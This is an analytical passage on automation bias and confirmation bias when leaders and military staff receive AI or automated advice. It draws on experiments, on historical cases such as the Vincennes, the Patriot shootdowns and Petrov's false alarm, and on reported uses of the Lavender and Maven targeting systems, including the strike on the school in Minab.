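Leaders have to answer to inquiries, voters and historians. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In the 1998 paper that defined automation bias, Mosier's group put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

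Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can do little to increase the feeling. The same could be true of a head of government. But the researchers looked for a link between feeling accountable and checking more only after the experiment, and they could not assign that feeling at random. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, without one causing the other.

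Leaders' behavior probably also depends on what they have to answer for. A leader who expects an inquiry into whether the decision was right has a reason to phone a second radar station, while one who expects voters to punish hesitation has a reason not to. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that most research on accountability has been about people dealing with other people, so it offers little help in predicting which pressure would be stronger when the adviser is a machine.

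### Paired experiments on elites and the public

Political scientists have argued for years about whether students can stand in for leaders in experiments. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor argue that highly experienced elites are more likely than students to show the attributes of rational decision-making. If they are right, many biases found in laboratories would be weaker in leaders.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) collected studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how much each of 162 experimental treatments changed the two groups' answers. The effects differed significantly in 39 cases (24%), or in 19 (12%) after he corrected for the number of comparisons. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the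 differences between elites and the public.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 treatments that they thought did not belong, such as placebos, and combined similar ones from the same study. The conclusion still held, but they noticed that few of the treatments had affected anyone.

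| Treatments compared | Elites and public differed significantly, after correction |
| --- | --- |
| All of Kertzer's | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After removals and combining | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those that clearly affected the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those that clearly affected elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Two groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither of them. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of how similar the groups are when something does affect them.

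The 63% is probably too high, though. Elite samples were often small, and in a small sample an effect usually reaches significance only if the estimate is large, sometimes by luck. Selecting significant effects therefore favors cases in which elites seem unusual. The true figure could lie anywhere between the extremes, and a significant difference may mean only that both groups have the same bias to different degrees.

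Kertzer also compared the groups' opinions on foreign policy. Much of the difference came from the groups' basic characteristics rather than from elites' expertise. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, for example, the correlation between elite and public attitudes was 0.90 in 1986 and 0.76 in 1998. This suggests that researchers could improve experiments on AI advice at little expense by recruiting members of the public who resemble ministers in age, education and sex, although this would not reproduce the effect of holding power.

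In five experiments, Bram likewise found that local politicians, state legislators and the public differed little in their willingness to entrench their own party's power. Expertise might not help there anyway, because the question is one of self-interest.

Experience does not seem to stop leaders from interpreting evidence through their existing views. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Kertzer and two colleagues asked members of Israel's parliament to judge how credible an adversary's signals of resolve were. Their answers varied with their general outlook on foreign policy rather than with their military or political experience. Similarly, two ministers could read the same AI assessment of an adversary's intentions and disagree about what it proved. Some of that disagreement may be reasonable, just as people can reasonably put more trust in advice that agrees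 with their views.

Together, these studies give no good reason to assume that leaders are immune to automation bias or confirmation bias. They are weaker evidence of how often leaders would show these biases, since a finding that half of students follow wrong advice does not mean that half of ministers would.

### Executives, managers and AI

Few experiments have given AI advice to leaders. In one that *Harvard Business Review* described in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives saw Nvidia's recent share prices and forecast what the price would be in a month. Half then discussed the question with colleagues, half asked ChatGPT questions, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts turned out worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious.

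This experiment is closer to a leader's situation than most of the others, because the participants had authority at work, gave a first answer and chose what to ask ChatGPT. But everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month. If the price had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate, so the result is poor evidence that ChatGPT makes executives less accurate in general. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it did not depend on what the share price did next. It may also reflect the difference between working alone and talking in a group, since the participants who used ChatGPT did not discuss its answers with colleagues.

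The security of a leader's position may affect whose advice they want. Board Agenda's *Why insecure leaders trust algorithms over advisers* (2019) describes three experiments by the psychologist Ingvild Müller Seljeseth, in which more than 500 business students answered questions as if they were leaders. Some were in a stable position and others risked losing theirs. Those in a stable position were more likely to take advice from earlier participants when estimating the number of peas in a jar. When forecasting share prices, those at risk were more likely to take advice from an algorithm than from earlier participants. They also resisted advice from a prominent human expert.

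Seljeseth's explanation is that a machine does not compete for the leader's job. A prime minister might believe a chatbot over a foreign minister who is plotting to replace them, even if the foreign minister knows far more about the adversary. Since a crisis often threatens the leader's position as well as the country, it could make the leader rely less on colleagues and more on software. However, students who imagine losing a post have much less to fear than a prime minister, and preferring a source is not the same as relying on it too much.

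Seljeseth's result is compatible with See's because power and security are different. A dictator who fears a coup has a great deal of power but little security. Such a leader might discount human advice both because they are powerful and because they are insecure, but it is harder to predict how much weight they would give an algorithm. An experiment would have to vary power and security separately to find out.

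Surveys cover more people but show less about what they do. Radu (2026), in *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers*, analysed the answers of 7,637 managers and supervisors in 28 countries and put 30.9% of them in a high-risk group for bias from AI. To qualify, a person had to meet three conditions:

- use the internet for at least four hours on a typical day (53.6% did)
- have a lot of freedom to organise their own work (82.7%)
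- have a lot of influence over their organisation's policies (60.1%)

If these three conditions were unrelated, about 27% of people would meet all of them by chance, so the 30.9% mostly reflects where Radu set the thresholds. She also reports that heavy digital use is the strongest predictor of being in the group, but it was bound to be a strong one because it is one of the three conditions.

The survey took place in 2022 and 2023 and did not ask about reliance on AI. A supervisor who watched films online every evening could count as high-risk, while one who asked a chatbot a single question before every big decision could count as safe. Radu's figure describes how many managers might be exposed to a problem if internet use is a fair stand-in for AI use, but it does not show that any of them made a biased decision.

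*CEOs are turning to AI for business advice* (Lazarus, 2025) reports an SAP poll in which 74% of executives had more confidence in AI than in friends or colleagues for business advice, and 44% said they would let its reasoning override their own. The poll measured stated confidence rather than behavior, and SAP has an interest in the results because it sells business software. In the same article, SAP's own chief AI officer in North America says that most leaders go back to trusted data and human oversight for key strategic decisions. The executives may defer to AI on a sales forecast but not on a merger, and a decision about war differs even more from a sales forecast than a merger does.

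### Groups and advisers

A leader rarely considers a recommendation alone. Other people present could notice an AI system's mistake, or they could make the leader more confident in the mistaken advice.

Groups seem to share the biases of their members. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that can make conflict more likely, such as rejecting a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups showed these biases as much as individuals did, whether or not someone was in charge. Diverse groups were about as biased as like-minded ones.

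Groups may also hold on more firmly to their first judgment. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and other colleagues had individuals and groups judge how determined an adversary was, then gave them new information. The groups initially judged the adversary more determined than the individuals did, and changed their views less afterwards. Updating less can be sensible if a group has pooled more knowledge to begin with. But if a cabinet spends its first ten minutes agreeing that an attack is coming, an AI assessment that contradicts this may sway the cabinet less than it would have swayed the president alone. If the meeting instead opens with a mistaken AI assessment, the same tendency would make the mistake harder to correct.

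Who is in the room also matters. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), by Kertzer and three others, examined 2,685 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. The records cannot fully separate advisers' influence from the president's choice of whom to invite. Advisers could also influence how leaders use AI, by arguing for the reports that suit them.

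Time pressure may favour hawkish choices. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Kertzer and two colleagues, combined an experiment on time pressure with studies of thinking styles, Cold War officials' language and Ronald Reagan's decisions. It concluded that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favours diplomacy. A rushed leader might therefore accept an AI system's advice to strike more readily than its advice to wait. Holbrook's drone missions suggest the opposite, because the robotRmore easily persuaded participants not to kill than to kill, but those participants had time to think and no attack to avenge.

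A wargame with serving officials could test these influences together. Some teams would receive an AI assessment that was wrong in some rounds. Half of these teams would see it before discussing the crisis and half afterwards. Other teams would receive the same text from a human analyst. The organisers would also need to record what junior players left out of their briefings, because staff may filter advice before it reaches the leader.

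### What staff pass on

Good advice can fail to reach a leader for reasons unrelated to the leader's psychology. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had not systematically used crowd forecasting, which often predicts events more accurately than traditional analysis. The interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. An AI system's estimate could meet the same obstacles, and the organisation would then behave as if it had algorithm aversion, even if the leader would gladly have read the estimate.

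Staff can also let through too much of what a leader wants to hear. An aide who knows that the president expects an attack might ask several AI systems, or word the question several ways, and pass on an answer that agrees. The aide may do this without being dishonest, because it is easy to dismiss the unwelcome answers as failed attempts.

This selection can make a report almost uninformative. Suppose each answer independently has a 90% chance of reporting an attack if one is coming and a 30% chance if none is. A leader who is 50% sure an attack is coming then receives one answer that reports an attack. The table shows how sure the leader should be if the aide would have passed on any answer in the set that reported an attack.

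| Answers the aide collected | Chance that at least one wrongly reports an attack when none is coming | How sure the leader should be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 66% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

A leader who doesn't know about the other answers will be 75% sure in every row. This can happen even if neither the leader nor the AI system is biased. Real systems often make the same mistakes as each other, so extra answers would usually do less damage than the table suggests. But an aide who rewords the question until the answer changes could do more damage.

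Leaders would find this kind of selection hard to notice themselves, though it is easy to detect from the records. Staff could settle the wording of a question before anyone sees an answer, keep every answer, and state in the briefing how many they collected and how many disagreed. A president would then know, for example, that only one system out of five had reported an attack, instead of hearing only that "the AI" had reported one.

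## Air defence and missile warning cases before modern AI

Experiments cannot put people in a real battle or give them a real warning of nuclear war, so this section uses four historical cases. They involved a warship, air-defence batteries, a warning bunker and an intelligence service. None of the systems used machine learning, but each gave people information about a threat that they had to judge.

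### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

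| | What the system recorded at launch | What the ship reported afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder codes | Mode III 6760 | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | No sensor reading of type | F-14 fighter |

A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III.

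The crew of the Vincennes had good reason to expect an attack. Commanders had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the shared military and civilian airfield from which the airliner took off. The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor might have concluded from this that an aircraft worth challenging was almost never an airliner, though the count of challenges left out nearly all of the more than 1,000 commercial flights that crossed the area every week.

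The airliner flew for about seven minutes. Captain William Rogers decided to fire roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The misidentification probably began with a stray reading. An operator selected the aircraft's track as it left Bandar Abbas and queried its transponder, but the device sending the queries didn't automatically follow the track. It kept querying the area around the airfield, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen that the captain used, which could not show altitude.

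One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. Rogers had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away but held off. When it was about 15 miles away, the crew member who relayed tracking information began reporting that it was descending. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on without checking the altitude on his own console, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

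Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The investigation supports the claim that it was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify aircraft types, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this was not an F-14. Operators could not tell an aircraft's size from the radar, and Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes followed civilian routes. An operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned a Mode II code.

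Aegis therefore had accurate data suggesting that the aircraft was not attacking, chiefly its steady climb, but it had not identified the aircraft correctly, so the crew did not disregard a correct identification. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone.

Navy medical experts suggested that the crew's reports contradicted Aegis's data because of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. That would be an extreme form of confirmation bias. It was not automation bias towards Aegis, because the crew's reports did not match the system's data. It does not look like algorithm aversion either, since nobody said they distrusted the system.

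Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The crew member may have read out the aircraft's falling range, and others may have mistaken it for altitude. Someone who believes an F-14 is attacking and hears "eleven, ten, nine" could easily imagine it diving from 11,000 feet to 9,000. In that case, expectation would have made the mistake easier to believe but would not have caused it.

The captain of another American ship, the frigate Sides, judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. But the Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. It is unclear which of these differences mattered.

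The crew's mistaken account also reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that the aircraft had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe spoke after the need to decide within minutes whether to fire had passed, but he still depended on the crew's reports.

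### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Before it hit the F-18, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told the Army psychologist John Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley points out in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

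The Army initially told units not to use the Patriot's automatic mode. Its attitude changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control every step. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic mode the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Training made crews more likely to believe the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army cut training and used less experienced crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

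The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary. Kahn and colleagues note that a person confirmed the engagement in at least one of the Patriot incidents. That incident must have been the Tornado shootdown, because the F-18 shootdown happened in automatic mode.

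The Tornado shootdown was a clear commission error, since the crew acted on a wrong classification. It may not meet Jovchevski's stricter definition of automation bias, which requires contradicting evidence within reach. The Defense Science Board found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft by transponder performed very poorly, and that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters. The crew may have had few ways to check the display other than waiting, which would have been frightening if they believed that a missile was heading for their own radar.

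After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile as it neared the supposed target, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it.

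The officer took the track seriously enough to prepare, but never decided to fire. He had either forgotten or never known what the system would do, which is a different failure from trusting its advice too much. The commanders used standby to prevent a hasty shot, but this precaution worked only while everyone remembered that nothing else would prevent one.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18%) were friendly fire. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful. Trusting the system had therefore served the crews well against the threat they had trained for.

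Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots. Researchers can't measure automation bias from the 18% or the one in 20,000 without knowing how many false tracks the crews saw and rejected.

### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the alert was real. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

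Most of what we know about Petrov's reasons comes from interviews he gave years later. David Hoffman reported in the Washington Post's *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999) that Petrov made up his mind after about five minutes. He had often heard that an American attack would be enormous, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which the military had rushed into service, and ground radar showed no attack. Pavel Aksenov's BBC article *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) adds that the computer gave its alert the highest level of reliability, and that Petrov's instructions were to rely on it.

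The lack of ground radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm at that point, because missiles launched from the United States would still have been below the radar's horizon. The small number of missiles reported and the newness of the system were better reasons to doubt the warning.

Petrov believed that a real attack would be massive, and this helped him test the alert. A massive attack should have produced far more than five reported launches, while a fault could easily produce five, so by the Bayesian benchmark he was right to trust the system less.

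The Vincennes crew's belief was harder to test. An F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the absence of radar signals proved little. An attacker could also hide in a civilian air corridor or use a civilian code. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and the crew got the altitude wrong.

Petrov could have been wrong too, and he told the BBC that he had never been certain the alarm was false. The United States might have opened a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, to prevent retaliation. If it had, his decision might now be a standard example of confirmation bias.

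Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is hard to know, because Petrov could pass on a warning but could not order a launch, and as the minutes passed, his superiors would have seen that ground radar still showed no missiles. But he controlled what they heard first, and if he had reported an attack, they would have had very little time to overcome that first impression.

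### The RYAN programme

In 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began collecting signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise invasion of 1941 and feared another. They had months or years to interpret the results, so RYAN is a test case for how fear affects leaders' reading of evidence when they have plenty of time.

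*Instructions from the Centre* (1991), by the historian Christopher Andrew and the former KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, reproduces orders that Moscow sent to its London office in 1983. Officers had to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood donation centres. Gordievsky, who worked in that office while spying for Britain, said officers reported alarming signs even when they did not believe them, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more.

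Fear of an attack could itself increase the number of warning signs that officers report. Suppose officers check 100 indicators each month, and each has a 10% chance of looking suspicious for some innocent reason. They will find about 10 warning signs in an average month even if nobody is planning an attack. If Moscow becomes worried and adds 200 similar indicators, they will find about 30. A leader who sees only the totals might conclude that the West has stepped up its preparations, when the increase came from Moscow checking more indicators.

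To avoid this, Moscow would have needed to know how often each sign appeared in ordinary months and to collect signs that no attack was coming. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (2014), by Bernd Schaefer, Nate Jones and Benjamin Fischer, presents East German intelligence files that include a 1984 KGB list of almost 300 indicators.

The KGB also had a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items, using factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984, the Soviet score was about 45.

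This score measured relative strength and did not directly measure whether the United States intended to attack. Leaders could read it as a warning only if they already believed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. A bad year for the Soviet economy could then look like a step towards war. Leaders who treated the score as independent confirmation would have counted their own assumption twice, like the leader whose staff enter his estimate into a system and then show him the result.

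Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an imminent nuclear attack in 1983. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later argued that the agencies had taken Soviet fears too lightly. Some accounts say that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, almost started a nuclear war. Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact archives to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYAN, the Soviet programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was nowhere near operational during the exercise. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he had found the work on RYAN a waste of time.

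The documents are therefore good evidence of what the KGB asked its officers to look for, but much weaker evidence that the answers changed what any Soviet leader believed. If leaders did believe the score, they showed both automation bias and confirmation bias by trusting a model too much because its output matched what they already believed.

### What the cases can prove

Once the outcome is known, it is easy to fit either bias to the same events.

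| Case | Explained by trust in a system | Explained by prior belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | The crew believed a stray transponder reading | The crew expected an attack and saw one |
| Tornado | The crew accepted a false classification | The crew had trained to expect missiles |
| Petrov | He distrusted a new system | He believed that a real attack would be massive |
| RYAN | Leaders trusted the indicators and the score | Leaders already feared a surprise attack |

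Both explanations can be true, and these cases can't show how much each contributed. That would require comparable crews with different expectations or displays. The Vincennes tapes come closest to settling part of the question, because they show what information was available to the crew. The crew's memories are much less reliable. Several members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet before or at the moment the missiles hit. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the plane was already falling into the sea.

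Investigators who know the outcome may also overestimate how clear the warning signs were. The Army inquiry into the F-18 shootdown recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. His own account needs similar caution, because he had warned the Army about automation in 1992 and says an investigator told him that his paper had predicted everything. A fair test of his warnings would also include the automated systems that caused no accidents.

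People remember these cases because of how they ended. When a Patriot crew rejected a false track, there was no wreckage, and Hawley knew of close calls in 1991 only from anecdotes. Two shootdowns could mean that crews fired on two of four false tracks or two of 200. Near misses in missile warning are even easier to hide. The public did not hear of Petrov until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

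The cases are also one-sided, because no country has faced a real nuclear missile attack with a modern warning system. Every officer who doubted such an alarm has therefore been right, which may make doubt look wiser than it is. The danger of failing to respond to a real attack is easier to see at sea. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark, which failed to defend itself. The Vincennes crew knew about the Stark, and the memory of that failure was one of Rogers's reasons for firing.

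These cases show that experienced people can misreport accurate data and that trained crews can act on a false classification. To estimate how often either happens, armed forces would have to record every alarm, including those that crews correctly dismissed, and what each crew expected before the alarm sounded.

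## AI advice in recent wars and governments

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets and write intelligence reports, and some politicians ask chatbots for advice. Most public knowledge comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. Nobody has published records like the Vincennes tapes for these systems, so it is often unclear what the software showed its users or what they believed beforehand.

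### Lavender and the rules for using it

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used early in the Gaza war to identify suspected militants. The report relied mainly on six anonymous intelligence officers. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the report as evidence that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong up to 10% of the time.

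These officers had first-hand knowledge, but the 20-second figure is one person's recollection rather than an average from logs. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for widespread use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that it was right about 90% of the time. They said that Lavender gave people scores and commanders decided how high a score made someone a target. Lowering that threshold produced more targets and more mistakes. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. Under that order, an officer who doubted Lavender could still have approved a strike that killed a family.

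In experiments, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI. That reluctance may have little effect if orders leave someone only 20 seconds to decide.

### When an order has the same effect as bias

In an invented example, a system labels 1,000 people as militants, 100 of them wrongly. A 20-second check catches five of these mistakes, while a full check catches 80. The table shows how many of the mistaken labels two officers would approve.

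| | Officer who thinks the system is never wrong | Officer who thinks it is wrong 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders allow 20 seconds per name | 95 | 95 |
| Orders allow as long as the officer needs | 95 | 20 |

Extra time makes no difference to the first officer, who sees no point in a full check, but the second uses it to catch most of the mistakes. Under the 20-second order, both approve the same people, so no one could tell from their approvals which of them trusted the system too much. Automation bias causes additional deaths only when the officer has time to check fully and doesn't.

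The commander who set the limit may also have trusted the system too much, or may have known that 10% of the names were wrong and accepted that. Accepting that error rate would be a decision about how many innocent people may die rather than a mistaken belief about software. To tell which happened, investigators would need the order, along with evidence of what the commander knew about the system's accuracy and what officers did when they had time to spare.

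### Maven and the speed of targeting

The United States used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, to plan its strikes on Iran in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military personnel plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

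The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, gives the most detailed account of how the military used Maven. Staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

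This speed alone does not show that anyone relied on Maven too much. Software can save hours by fetching files and plotting locations without weakening any checks. It becomes dangerous if it cuts the time in which someone would have noticed a mistake.

Reports also differ on what the AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Part of the difference may be wording, since "suggesting a target" could mean finding a new site or ranking one already on a list. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger system and quotes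 the scholar Anthony King's complaint that writing on military AI neglects the organisations that use it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the country responsible.

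The Pentagon has not released its full report. In October 2026, its officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows about the findings mainly from officials who took part in the inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

The best-supported finding is that the targeting data was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

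NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June report in The New York Times that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. The reported age may be wrong, or the military's images may have been less clear. Someone may also have overlooked the school in the images, which is the only one of these explanations that involves misreading the evidence.

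The evidence about trust in Maven is weaker. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its account of its duties suggests that staff expected a check that nobody had promised.

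If staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the data was current, they made an omission error. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did give alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, people overrode a correct warning to save time, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias.

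Both accounts could be true of different people. One group could have dismissed the alerts while preparing the target, and another could have received the target later with no alert attached and assumed there was no problem. The second group would have been relying on the first group's work as much as on the software. A full report could settle this by stating who saw each alert and what the screen showed the people who approved the strike.

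It is also unclear whether Maven ranked the school as a target or people using the software chose it. The site was apparently already a candidate when it went into Maven, with its old classification, alongside other potential targets. It emerged as one of those recommended for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets, but notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

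Even if the software ranked the school highly, people working without it might have chosen the same site, because Central Command wanted to destroy the Revolutionary Guard's navy and the database listed the site as one of the navy's facilities. Investigators could test whether Maven made a difference by giving planners the same faulty data and asking them to draw up a target list without the software.

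### Who could have caught the mistake

Whether staff showed automation bias in Jovchevski's stricter sense depends on what they could have checked. Semafor reported that public information and satellite images showed the school, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. A planner who had an afternoon and could order a new image might fairly be called biased for not ordering one, but this would be harder to say of a planner who had a few minutes and a long list of targets.

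Officials also pointed to decisions made well above the planners. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that worked to prevent civilian deaths, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school. The officials listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, staff cuts and an order that shortened the time for finalising targets, although NDTV's article opens by blaming the strike on overreliance on AI.

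That order makes Minab an unusual case of time pressure. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel quoted by NDTV, distinguishes rushing to hit planned targets from responding to an attack that leaves no time to plan. The United States chose when to start the war, so its leaders could have given the planners another week, which a leader facing a missile alarm can't do. Minab is therefore better evidence of what happens when leaders rush their staff than of how leaders themselves behave in a crisis.

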